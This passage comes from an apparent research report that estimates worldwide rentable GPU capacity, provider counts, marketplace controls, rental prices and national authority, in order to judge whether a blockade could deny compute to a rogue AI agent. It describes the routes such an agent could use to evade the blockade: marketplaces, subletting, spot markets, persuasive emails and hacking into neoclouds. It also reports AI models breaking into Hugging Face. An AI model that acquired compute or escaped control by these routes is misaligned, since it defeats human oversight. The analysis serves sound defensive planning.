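| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Owned by Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly owned by Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

Of the two figures for renters, the one for OpenAI is better. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using the mix of products Nvidia had been selling. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e.

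For Anthropic, the main source is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, roughly 75% of OpenAI's power. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small. However, Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even smaller fleet. On the other hand, Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana had 470,000 H100e of Trainium chips at the end of 2025, probably all or nearly all for Anthropic, and that another in Mississippi had about 200,000, probably also for Anthropic. Since Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, a total above 1 million H100e is believable.

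OpenAI and Anthropic together were therefore renting about 2.9 million H100e, or 18% to 24% of all the chips operating worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install. Their share of the chips for rent was much larger. Both have kept growing. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter alone, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Epoch AI expected their fleets to grow about fourfold during 2026 while the world's stock grew threefold, so the share left for everyone else is probably shrinking.

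This helps a blockade, because a chip that OpenAI is using around the clock isn't available to a rogue agent unless the agent takes over part of OpenAI's account. But the agent's options then depend on a small remainder of capacity, and companies disclose much less about it.

### Chips that two firms rent out

Microsoft is both CoreWeave's largest customer and one of its competitors. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents some of them to its own customers. If Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's chips matches its share of CoreWeave's revenue, Microsoft was using about 0.38 million of CoreWeave's 0.85 million H100e. Adding up the capacity that both companies sell could count all of those chips twice.

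Revenue figures can also count the same machines more than once. A customer may pay Microsoft, which pays CoreWeave, which pays Core Scientific for the building. All three companies then report revenue from one set of machines. Counting chips by owner avoids this, but the owner may not be the company that can refuse a customer.

Suppose a rogue agent rents one of CoreWeave's machines through Microsoft. Only Microsoft can close the agent's account. Even if CoreWeave were told which machine to switch off, the agent could move to another one through the same account. To keep the agent out permanently without Microsoft's help, CoreWeave would have to stop serving Microsoft, which provides almost half of its revenue.

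For resold chips, the reseller's decision matters more than the owner's. A blockade that included Microsoft would cover the CoreWeave chips that Microsoft resells even if CoreWeave didn't take part, but without Microsoft it would probably miss them, even if CoreWeave joined. The same would apply to the chips Google rents from SpaceX if Google offers them to cloud customers instead of using them itself.

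Chips under long contracts can also become available to new customers through resale. CoreWeave has the right to resell some of the capacity that its customers have committed to pay for. The new customer then has an account with CoreWeave, which CoreWeave can close like any other.

### Estimated shares by type of provider

No published source divides rentable capacity among all the types of provider, so the table below is an original calculation for the end of 2025. It uses the ownership figures from the previous section and these assumptions:

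- Google rents out 0.9–2.2 million H100e, while Meta and xAI rent out none.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together rent out 50–80% of their chips.
- Chinese companies rent out between one-third and two-thirds of theirs.
- The 15 or so largest neoclouds after CoreWeave own 0.4–1.5 million H100e, with a central guess of 0.85 million. All major neoclouds rent out everything they own.
- Everyone else, from small hosts to government laboratories, rents out between one-third and two-thirds of what remains.
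- About 70% of the chips that had been sold were running, the midpoint of Epoch AI's two scenarios.
- Among running chips for rent, 0.5–2% were free at hyperscalers and major neoclouds, 1–10% at Chinese clouds and 2–20% at small hosts.

Each central estimate is the midpoint of its range, except that Google's is Epoch AI's median and the one for the neoclouds after CoreWeave is a guess of 0.85 million.

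| Type of provider | Installed, million H100e | Rentable, million H100e | Share of rentable | Available, thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 14.2 | 6.1 (4.3–7.7) | 64% (50–75%) | 20–85 |
| Major neoclouds | 1.7 | 1.7 (1.3–2.4) | 18% (11–31%) | 6–24 |
| Chinese clouds | 1.1 | 0.6 (0.4–0.7) | 6% (3–10%) | 4–40 |
| Small hosts and everyone else | 2.45 | 1.2 (0.6–1.9) | 13% (5–25%) | 17–170 |
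| xAI | 0.55 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **9.6 (7–12)** | **100%** | **about 50–320** |

*Original calculation. Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

The hyperscalers own 71% of installed capacity but about 64% of rentable capacity, because they keep many more chips for themselves than neoclouds do. The table counts each chip under its owner. If the chips that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave are counted as Microsoft's, the hyperscalers' share of rentable capacity rises to about 68% and the major neoclouds' share falls to about 14%.

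The row for small hosts is the least reliable because it is whatever remains after the other subtractions. It includes medium-sized neoclouds in Asia and the Middle East, so hosts with a few dozen or a few hundred GPUs each may have only a fraction of the 1.2 million H100e.

About 6.7 million of the 9.6 million rentable H100e were running, and OpenAI and Anthropic were using around 44% of those. If their fleets quadruple in 2026 while rentable capacity triples, their share will rise to close to 60%.

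The figures in the "available" column are mostly guesses. CoreWeave's statements support a low percentage for large neoclouds, but no disclosures support the percentages for Chinese clouds and small hosts. Small hosts had between 10% and 85% of the capacity a new customer could get, depending on which ends of the ranges are right. Rental prices are better evidence of availability, since a provider with many idle machines has a reason to charge less. Even the lowest total, about 50,000 H100e, could run roughly 25,000 copies of a model that needs two H100s, if the available chips were suitable.

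## How many small providers there are: counts and listings

A blockade's organisers would need to know whom to contact, which the capacity estimate for small hosts in the table above doesn't show. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, keeps a list of GPU cloud providers that is more useful for this. It had 323 names in September 2026, up from 124 two years earlier. Neither number shows how many firms would have to agree to a blockade, because some listed firms own no chips and one, Vast.ai, rents out machines for more than a thousand owners.

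### Four counts in two years

The first count dates from October 2024, when *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) divided the market into four groups: hyperscalers; four "neocloud giants" (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius); smaller "emerging" neoclouds; and brokers, platforms and aggregators that connect GPU owners with customers. Nanos and colleagues later gave the total for that month as 124. Patel and Nishball named seven hyperscalers and mentioned "a couple dozen" emerging neoclouds. With the four giants, that makes only about 35 firms, so either most of the 124 were brokers, platforms or aggregators, or "a couple dozen" was meant loosely.

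The three later counts come from ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds.

| Published | Providers tracked | Providers reviewed | Added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 124 | – | – |
| March 2025 | 169 | 26 | about 8 |
| November 2025 | 209 | 84 | about 5 |
| September 2026 | 323 | 77 | about 11 |

SemiAnalysis counts a provider as tracked if it knows of the firm and puts it on its map of the market. The November 2025 map covered neoclouds, hyperscalers, marketplaces and sovereign projects. Reviewing a provider takes more work, so SemiAnalysis has reviewed far fewer than it tracks. It reviewed 40% of the firms it tracked in 2025 but only 24% in 2026, so most of the recent additions have been listed but not reviewed.

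Of the 77 providers in the latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), 19 earned a medal (platinum, gold, silver or bronze). Another 15 received a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. SemiAnalysis awarded 37 medals in 2025 but has since raised its standards, so the drop doesn't mean that half of the good providers disappeared.

A firm without a medal could still be useful to a rogue agent. ClusterMAX rates managed clusters, which are large groups of machines that the provider sets up and maintains for a customer. An agent that needs two GPUs has little use for such a cluster. A firm could also fail the 2025 test by offering nothing newer than an A100, which is enough to run some of the downloadable models described earlier.

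Poor reliability wouldn't deter a small customer much either. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) compares a top-rated provider with a weaker one whose hardware fails more often and takes longer to repair. It estimates that lost working time would add about 21% to the bill for a training run on thousands of GPUs at the weaker provider, and 6% at the better one. For finished models that each run on a single machine, the weaker provider's failures would add only about 0.5%, even if each repair took eight hours. The paper gives this as the reason companies that serve AI models can make good use of idle machines at low-rated providers around the world, and the same reasoning would apply to a rogue agent.

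### Why a count is not a measure of capacity

Each provider counts as one, whatever its size. In October 2024, most emerging neoclouds had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or hadn't installed any yet, and most clusters neoclouds were building had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, according to Patel and Nishball. CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 800 times as large as a cluster of 1,024 H100s.

SemiAnalysis's market-share estimates suggest that the firms at the bottom of the list add very little capacity. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) estimated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that the 26 firms they rated in March 2025 had about 90% of the GPU rental market by volume. In November, Nanos and colleagues put the share of the 84 firms they had reviewed at 95%. That leaves about 5% for the other 125 firms on the list at the time. If rentable capacity was about 9.6 million H100e, as estimated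 above, those 125 firms had roughly 480,000 H100e in total, or fewer than 4,000 each on average. Both percentages are round numbers, and they would be too high if SemiAnalysis had missed many firms.

Some firms on the list have no chips of their own, so counting brokers, platforms and aggregators alongside the owners counts the same hardware twice. Fluidstack, which had a gold medal in 2025, is harder to classify. It quoted SemiAnalysis's description of it as a "hired gun" that organisations bring in to turn mediocre data centres into a first-rate service, and a firm that does this can add a name to the list without adding any chips.

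Other firms have chips, or plan to, but a new customer can't rent them. In the 2025 edition, SemiAnalysis listed providers as "Unavailable" if they hadn't launched despite marketing that suggested otherwise, had sold all their capacity, or served only secure government customers. None of these could have taken on a rogue agent as an ordinary customer at the time, though those that hadn't launched may do so later.

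The rise from 124 to 323 is partly real. Investors have put a lot of money into neoclouds, and Patel and colleagues already had the impression in early 2025 that the list was growing daily. But SemiAnalysis has also been searching more widely. It had interviewed more than 140 customers of GPU clouds by November 2025 and well over 200 by September 2026, and any of them might have mentioned a supplier that was new to the researchers. Providers also have a reason to get in touch, because they can advertise a good rating. Discovering a host that has been in business for five years raises the total by one, just as adding a new company does. A blockade therefore did not necessarily need 114 more participants in September 2026 than in November 2025.

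Other counts differ because they use other definitions. For the first ClusterMAX edition, Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* listed a total of 131 companies, not 169. The article noted that SemiAnalysis's market map also included brokers, platforms, aggregators and management software, so the gap may depend on which of these a reader counts. A market-research summary, *Strategic Intelligence*, put the number of neoclouds at more than 100 worldwide, with only 10 to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States.

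Directories that draw on public sources can be wrong. viabandwidth, a directory of GPU providers, wrongly lists SemiAnalysis as a company that owns and rents out GPUs, and marks the entry as high confidence.

### Price-comparison sites as a second census

Websites that compare rental prices offer another way to count providers. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which updates every five minutes, listed 40 providers in early September 2026. That is about an eighth of SemiAnalysis's total from the same month.

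GPUTable's list is as mixed as SemiAnalysis's. It includes Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, marketplaces such as Vast.ai, and services such as Replicate and Baseten that host models for software developers. Runpod appears twice, because its "Community" offering has a separate entry, so the list covers at most 39 companies. None of the large Chinese clouds is on it.

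The counts probably differ mainly because a price-comparison site needs prices it can collect automatically. Many firms on SemiAnalysis's map have no public prices because they sell whole clusters and negotiate each contract, and others have nothing to sell yet.

The shorter list is the better place to start a blockade against a small agent, because firms that publish an hourly price often let customers sign up online and start a machine within minutes, which is the easiest way for an agent to rent. But blocking access to only these firms wouldn't be enough, because an agent they had all turned away could still ask the others for a quote, and current models can easily write a convincing business email.

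Neither list includes the individual owners who rent out their machines through marketplaces. Vast.ai alone has more of these owners than there are firms on both lists combined.

### One marketplace, many owners

Vast.ai had nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines from more than 1,000 independent owners in March 2026, according to its announcement *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026). That is about five machines per owner and four GPUs per machine. The smallest owners have a "homelab" of one to four servers. Supply had grown by 48% in a year. Even if all the GPUs were H100s, they would be only about 0.2% of the world's rentable capacity, and some are much weaker.

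These owners don't choose their customers. A customer opens an account with Vast.ai and starts a rental by accepting an owner's offer. Customers can pay by credit card or through the cryptocurrency services Coinbase and Crypto.com, according to *Vast.ai*, a review of the platform by Nanos, Nishball and Patel.

An owner has only crude ways to end a rental. According to Vast.ai's *list machine*, when a listing expires, new customers can no longer rent the machine, but existing jobs stay on it until the customers end them. Owners must not interfere with a rented machine, and one that goes offline during a job may permanently lose some of its reliability rating. An owner could still disconnect the machine, but the customer would keep its account and could move to one of the other 4,999 machines.

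Vast.ai, however, can stop a customer's work on all of them. In an early forum post titled *Vast.ai*, the company's staff explained that if a customer's balance goes negative, the platform stops the customer's rented machines and later deletes the data on them. Vast.ai could presumably use the same controls to remove a customer for another reason.

TensorDock, a similar marketplace, has *Terms of Service* that let it decide, at its sole discretion, to whom it sells computing services. The hardware owners sign a separate contract, the *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024), under which they provide computing power to people registered with TensorDock. If TensorDock turns someone away, none of these owners will serve that person through the platform, including owners who don't know about the blockade.

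A blockade would therefore need a marketplace's agreement rather than each owner's. If Vast.ai agreed to take part, its decision would cover more than 1,000 owners. If it stayed out, an owner who supported the blockade could do little more than take their own machines off the platform.

Vast.ai would still have to work out which customer to refuse. More than 19,000 people signed up in February 2026, or nearly 700 a day, compared with about 700 in the whole of February 2025. Over 14,000 customers were paying each month. Employees can hardly review each new account in detail, so software presumably admits almost everyone. An account running an AI agent wouldn't be suspicious either. Ramp, which handles business spending, lists Vast.ai under "agent hosting", so many of Vast.ai's legitimate customers probably run agents.

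A platform's refusal to serve a customer also has less effect if the platform's suppliers sell elsewhere. dstack runs a marketplace for machines from other cloud companies, so a customer whose account it suspends could go directly to one of those companies. Someone with four GPUs in a garage has fewer ways to find customers without a marketplace.

Some platforms only connect customers with cloud companies. Under Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, a customer sends a request through the platform to one or more of Nvidia's partner cloud companies, and the first to sign an agreement gets the business. Nvidia isn't a party to that agreement. It could perhaps keep a customer off the platform, but ending a rental would be up to the cloud company. A blockade would therefore need each of those companies to agree separately, even if Nvidia agreed.

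### Providers that cannot control their own machines

A provider can keep a promise to refuse an agent only if it controls who uses its machines. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, cast doubt on that control in a post that SemiAnalysis shared on 1 September 2026 and that Nanos and colleagues reproduced in full. He wrote that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity" and predicted that the next agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to greatly strengthen their security, and he urged companies whose AI models are good at cybersecurity to help them.

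*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published two days earlier, gives good evidence for the first part of his warning. The researchers tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and found simple flaws that had already been described publicly, in some cases more than three years before. Some let one customer see information about others and, in the worst case, run programs on another customer's machines. Before the article came out, the providers had either fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that they were fixing them. The researchers knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting security problems, a common practice among large technology companies.

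Smaller firms may have worse security. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that many emerging neoclouds weren't certified under even SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two common standards under which an outside auditor checks a company's security.

The second part of the warning is a prediction. The tests didn't show that an agent could take over a whole neocloud, and the 25 providers were a small fraction of the 323 on SemiAnalysis's list. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems less than two months before Sutskever's warning, so an attack on a cloud provider is plausible. A provider's consent to a blockade is less useful if it can't control its own machines. It can close an agent's account, but an agent that has broken in has no account to close, and the provider may not know it is there.

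## What rental prices say about spare capacity

Rental prices are a useful check on the rough estimates of available capacity above. The hourly price of renting an H100 roughly halved between late 2023 and late 2025, when providers had spare chips. That surplus ended in early 2026, when it became almost impossible to rent an H100. Renting began to get easier again in the autumn, mainly for small customers. Prices reflect these changes in spare capacity, sometimes after a delay, but nobody can use them to calculate how many chips are available.

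### The fall, 2023 to 2025

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The composite index averages prices across hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with extra weight on hyperscalers, and blends in a survey of contract prices. The other two columns show the middle half of prices for on-demand rental (by the hour, without a contract) and for one-year contracts.

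| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
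| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

*Dollars per GPU-hour.*

Rental prices were high in 2023 because Nvidia couldn't make H100s fast enough for the companies rushing to train models after ChatGPT's release. Supply then caught up. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's stock of AI chips grew about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Some companies that had reserved chips during the shortage also resold time they turned out not to need.

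Newer chips added to the downward pressure on rents. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably once Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, became common. Providers had large inventories and competed on price to keep their machines busy before that happened. Hyperscalers cut prices too. Amazon reduced its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a software firm that compares GPU prices.

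### The shortage of early 2026

The typical price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, despite expectations that rents would collapse. On-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

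SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mostly to demand. AI agents that work through long tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, use far more computing power than chatbots, and image and video generators were also growing quickly. Meanwhile, a steep rise in memory chip prices made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI labs also kept renewing their leases on old H100s and H200s, so those chips didn't return to the market.

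Downloadable models helped keep older chips in use. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper by Ornn, a firm that publishes GPU price indexes, estimates that the cheapest suitable downloadable model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of an equally capable closed one. That gives businesses a reason to rent older GPUs and run such models themselves. A rogue agent running on downloadable weights would compete with these businesses for the same machines.

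Rents for newer chips rose even faster. Tunguz, a venture investor, noted in April that Ornn's price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The B200's price was $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is almost double the April price, although the two figures may come from different indexes.

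SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current rate to lock in capacity for later. Long contracts are normally cheaper per hour than renting on demand, so these companies were evidently worried about future supply.

### The market in late 2026

In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it was starting to see a "broader pricing cooldown". According to a summary in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for very large clusters. This eliminated the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce.

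Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23% below the H200's market price of $6.53. SpaceX has good reason to find tenants quickly, because at that price the chips would bring in about $180 million a month.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this lease covers about 50,000 H100e. That is as much as the lowest estimate above of the total capacity a new customer could have rented worldwide at the end of 2025. The estimate could go out of date within weeks if a single large tenant leaves. But SpaceX would probably rent this block to large tenants.

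Contract prices for the B300 and GB300, two of Nvidia's newest products, fell by 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

Prices are not falling evenly, though. In the week to 28 November the B300's price fell by 5.7%, while those of the B200, H100 and H200 rose. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk had an interest in playing down the fall. But SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s for itself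 and would accept only machines that were already running, which suggests that the newest chips were still hard to get.

Rents for Blackwell chips are still far higher than they were in the spring, so the market has not returned to the surplus of 2025. It could loosen further in 2027, when JPMorgan expects chip makers to ship 23.3 million AI chips, up from 16.3 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia to free some chips for other customers. If Musk is right about the split, spare capacity is appearing first in small clusters, where it would help a rogue agent most.

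### What a price can and cannot reveal

The measured price of renting an H100 depends on whether it is based on completed rentals or advertised prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, 29% higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The $2.74 is an average of what customers paid, weighted by rental size. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, which pulls the average down. The $3.53 comes from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a firm with 50 GPUs counts about as much as one with 50,000. Advertised prices may also be higher because customers quickly rent the cheap machines, which then drop off the list, while overpriced ones stay on it. A small new customer would probably pay closer to $3.53.

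Discounts and differences in the sample could produce the same gap between the two in a market with no spare capacity, so the gap is not a reliable measure of idle machines.

Advertised prices can also fail to rise during a shortage. Between January and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite index slipped from $2.82 to $2.80, while the typical one-year contract price rose by about a third and on-demand machines sold out. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the machines fill up and the price stays the same. Utilisation, the fraction of machines in use, is therefore a better guide to demand in the on-demand market, but it is harder for outsiders to observe.

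Indexes can even differ on whether prices are rising. Carmen Li, founder of the price-data firm Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand neocloud prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had each risen 15–20% since January 2026. But SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 hardly moved in the first three months of the year, perhaps because it gives more weight to hyperscalers.

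Comparing chips across indexes is also risky. Ornn's price for an H200 in late November was $6.53, more than twice the $2.74 for an H100 in October. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which is valuable but seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Single listings are even weaker evidence. On 3 December the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a price-comparison page, showed an H200 on Runpod's community service for $0.50 an hour, 86% below that listing's usual price. Someone would have rented a real machine at that price almost immediately, so the listing was probably an error or a placeholder. The page as a whole is more informative. Of its 82 listings, mostly from marketplaces and small clouds, 24 were at least 20% cheaper than their 90-day median. This fits the other evidence that small customers were finding it easier to rent.

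China is mostly missing from all these indexes. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* reported in November that deals there are scattered and actual prices opaque, problems the new index is meant to fix. Until that index has some history, prices can't do much to narrow the wide estimate above for Chinese clouds.

Prices are therefore good evidence of whether spare capacity is growing or shrinking, especially when contract prices, completed rentals and reports of sold-out providers agree. They support the low shares of free chips assumed earlier for large providers in a tight market. They also suggest that this share can change several-fold within a year, so any estimate will soon be out of date.

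### The monthly cost of one machine

GPU servers usually hold eight GPUs, so renting one for a month (about 730 hours) uses 5,840 GPU-hours. The table multiplies that total by several prices from the second half of 2026. The two July prices come from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for a month |
|---|---|---|
| H100, cheapest marketplaces and small clouds, July | $1.38 | about $8,100 |
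| H100, completed neocloud rentals, October | $2.74 | about $16,000 |
| H100, median advertised price, October | $3.53 | about $20,600 |
| H100, Google's on-demand price, July | $11.06 | about $64,600 |
| B200, late November | $9.52 | about $55,600 |

At the median advertised price, an eight-GPU H100 machine costs about $20,600 a month. It could run four copies of the two-GPU model described earlier, for roughly $5,200 each.

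The most expensive H100 in the table rents for eight times as much as the cheapest, though the hardware is nearly the same. Hyperscalers are at the top of the price range, and marketplaces and small clouds are at the bottom. If a blockade included only the hyperscalers, a rogue agent would lose access to some of the most expensive machines on the market but could still rent the cheapest.

### Spare capacity and willingness to refuse

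When a provider turns a customer away, what it loses depends on whether someone else will take the machine. Suppose the going rate is *p* a month, the chance that another customer takes the machine is *u*, and the rogue agent offers *m* on top of the going rate. Accepting the agent brings in *p* + *m*, and refusing it brings in *up* on average. The cost of refusing is the difference:

*m* + (1 − *u*)*p*

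In a glut, a provider with an H100 machine that rents for $16,000 a month might have only a 50% chance of finding another customer. Refusing an agent that offers the normal price would then cost the provider an average of $8,000 a month, minus a small saving on electricity. In a severe shortage, another customer would certainly rent the machine, so refusing would cost nothing unless the agent offered more than other customers. If it offered 50% more, refusing would again cost $8,000 a month.

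A glut therefore weakens a blockade because providers lose income each time they refuse a customer. This matters most for small hosts, which have few long contracts to protect their income. CoreWeave earns almost all its revenue from such contracts, so losing one hourly rental would barely affect it, but that rental could be the whole income of someone with a single idle machine. The same pressure discourages identity checks, because each one risks losing an honest customer to a competitor who asks fewer questions. These effects follow from providers' incentives, and how strongly hosts would respond is uncertain.

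During the shortage in early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that providers were demanding larger advance payments and longer contracts, and could choose the customers that suited them best. They could presumably have demanded proof of identity too. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single machines, which would have shut out a small agent even without a blockade.

An agent with money could still get chips by displacing someone else. If a provider with fixed on-demand prices is sold out, the agent can't outbid existing customers and would have to wait for one to leave, though software can check for free machines every few seconds. Spot markets, where the price moves with demand, are easier to buy into. In the spring of 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, almost three times Ornn's price for the same chip.

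A blockaded buyer could also sublet GPUs from another customer, and subletting happens in both tight and loose markets. During the shortage, some customers divided up the clusters they had rented and sublet the parts. Now that the market is loosening, brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. These startups are in effect resellers, but they may not appear on any list of GPU providers, so a blockade's organisers might not know they have servers to rent.

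## Where the chips are: data-centre maps and national AI clouds

Every GPU that a rogue agent could rent, including one sublet by a startup, is in some country. A government that wanted a provider to turn the agent away would need authority over that provider, which could come from where the machines are, where the firm has its headquarters, or who controls the supply of chips. On each of these grounds, the United States probably has authority over more than half of the world's rentable capacity. But the studies behind that estimate mostly cover large sites and disagree about how much capacity other countries have.

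### Three kinds of authority

A government has territorial authority over machines within its borders. It has corporate authority over firms headquartered there, wherever those firms' machines are. It has supply authority if it controls exports of the chips, or of the spare parts and software updates that keep them running.

Territorial and corporate authority both follow recognised principles of international law, which *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies to data centres. The paper cautions that several governments may claim authority over the same site, and that a claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) also considers the nationality of the companies that supply the chips, and supply authority is a slightly broader version of that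 idea. A government with any of these kinds of authority may still lack a law that lets it use that authority against a single customer.

### An American cloud in Abu Dhabi

Microsoft's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are subject to all three kinds of authority. Microsoft needed export licences from the US Commerce Department to bring Nvidia chips into the country. By 2025 it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, and in September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US$15bln in UAE* reported that the newer chips would go into Microsoft's own data centres. Together, these chips amount to about 25,000 H100e, at roughly 0.3 H100e per A100.

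Suppose a rogue agent rents one of these machines through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Each kind of authority would allow a different response:

- The UAE has territorial authority. It could send officials to the building or cut the power, but the agent's account would still work, and the agent could start another machine in a different country within minutes.
- The United States has corporate authority over Microsoft. It could press the company to close the account, which would remove the agent from Abu Dhabi and from all of Microsoft's other data centres.
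- The United States also has supply authority. It could refuse the next licence, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. Withholding spare parts would probably take months or years to have much effect.

Corporate authority is therefore the most useful kind for a blockade, but it depends on who operates the machines. If an Emirati firm ran the same building, corporate authority would belong to the UAE, and the United States would have only supply authority.

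Authority over chip supply works best before the chips leave the country. Microsoft attributes its early licences largely to its work to meet American cybersecurity and national-security conditions. A future licence could also require the operator to refuse customers named in a blockade. The UAE itself made a similar bargain. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

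This leverage shrinks when licences become easier to get. In July 2026, the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE, including those on Nvidia's AI chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*). Microsoft is also expanding in the region and plans to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030 (Warner, 2026, *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*).

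### Maps of the largest sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 large AI computing systems. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance and China about 15%. The American systems added up to 850,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union.

Pilz and colleagues counted only systems that, when they started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new site needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s. This threshold excludes all small hosts and many neocloud clusters, which were often about that size or smaller. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the capacity that met their definition, but they still consider the country shares fairly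 reliable because they could check them against other data.

China's 15% share is partly a result of measuring performance in 16-bit arithmetic, in which China had about 21% as much computing power as the United States. In H100e, which use 8-bit arithmetic where a chip supports it, China had 13% as much, presumably because Chinese chips gain less from the switch to 8-bit.

The dataset has since grown. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned web page based on a later version, gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8% across 482 clusters with known locations.

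Epoch AI's separate database of AI data centres is more up to date and covers much more capacity. It began with 13 American sites that had about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% by 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. It lists 99 sites, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

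Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is particularly informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and then how many chips the building can hold. If it doesn't know which chips are inside, it infers them from what the owner has been buying. Its site estimates are therefore not a fully independent check on its ownership estimates.

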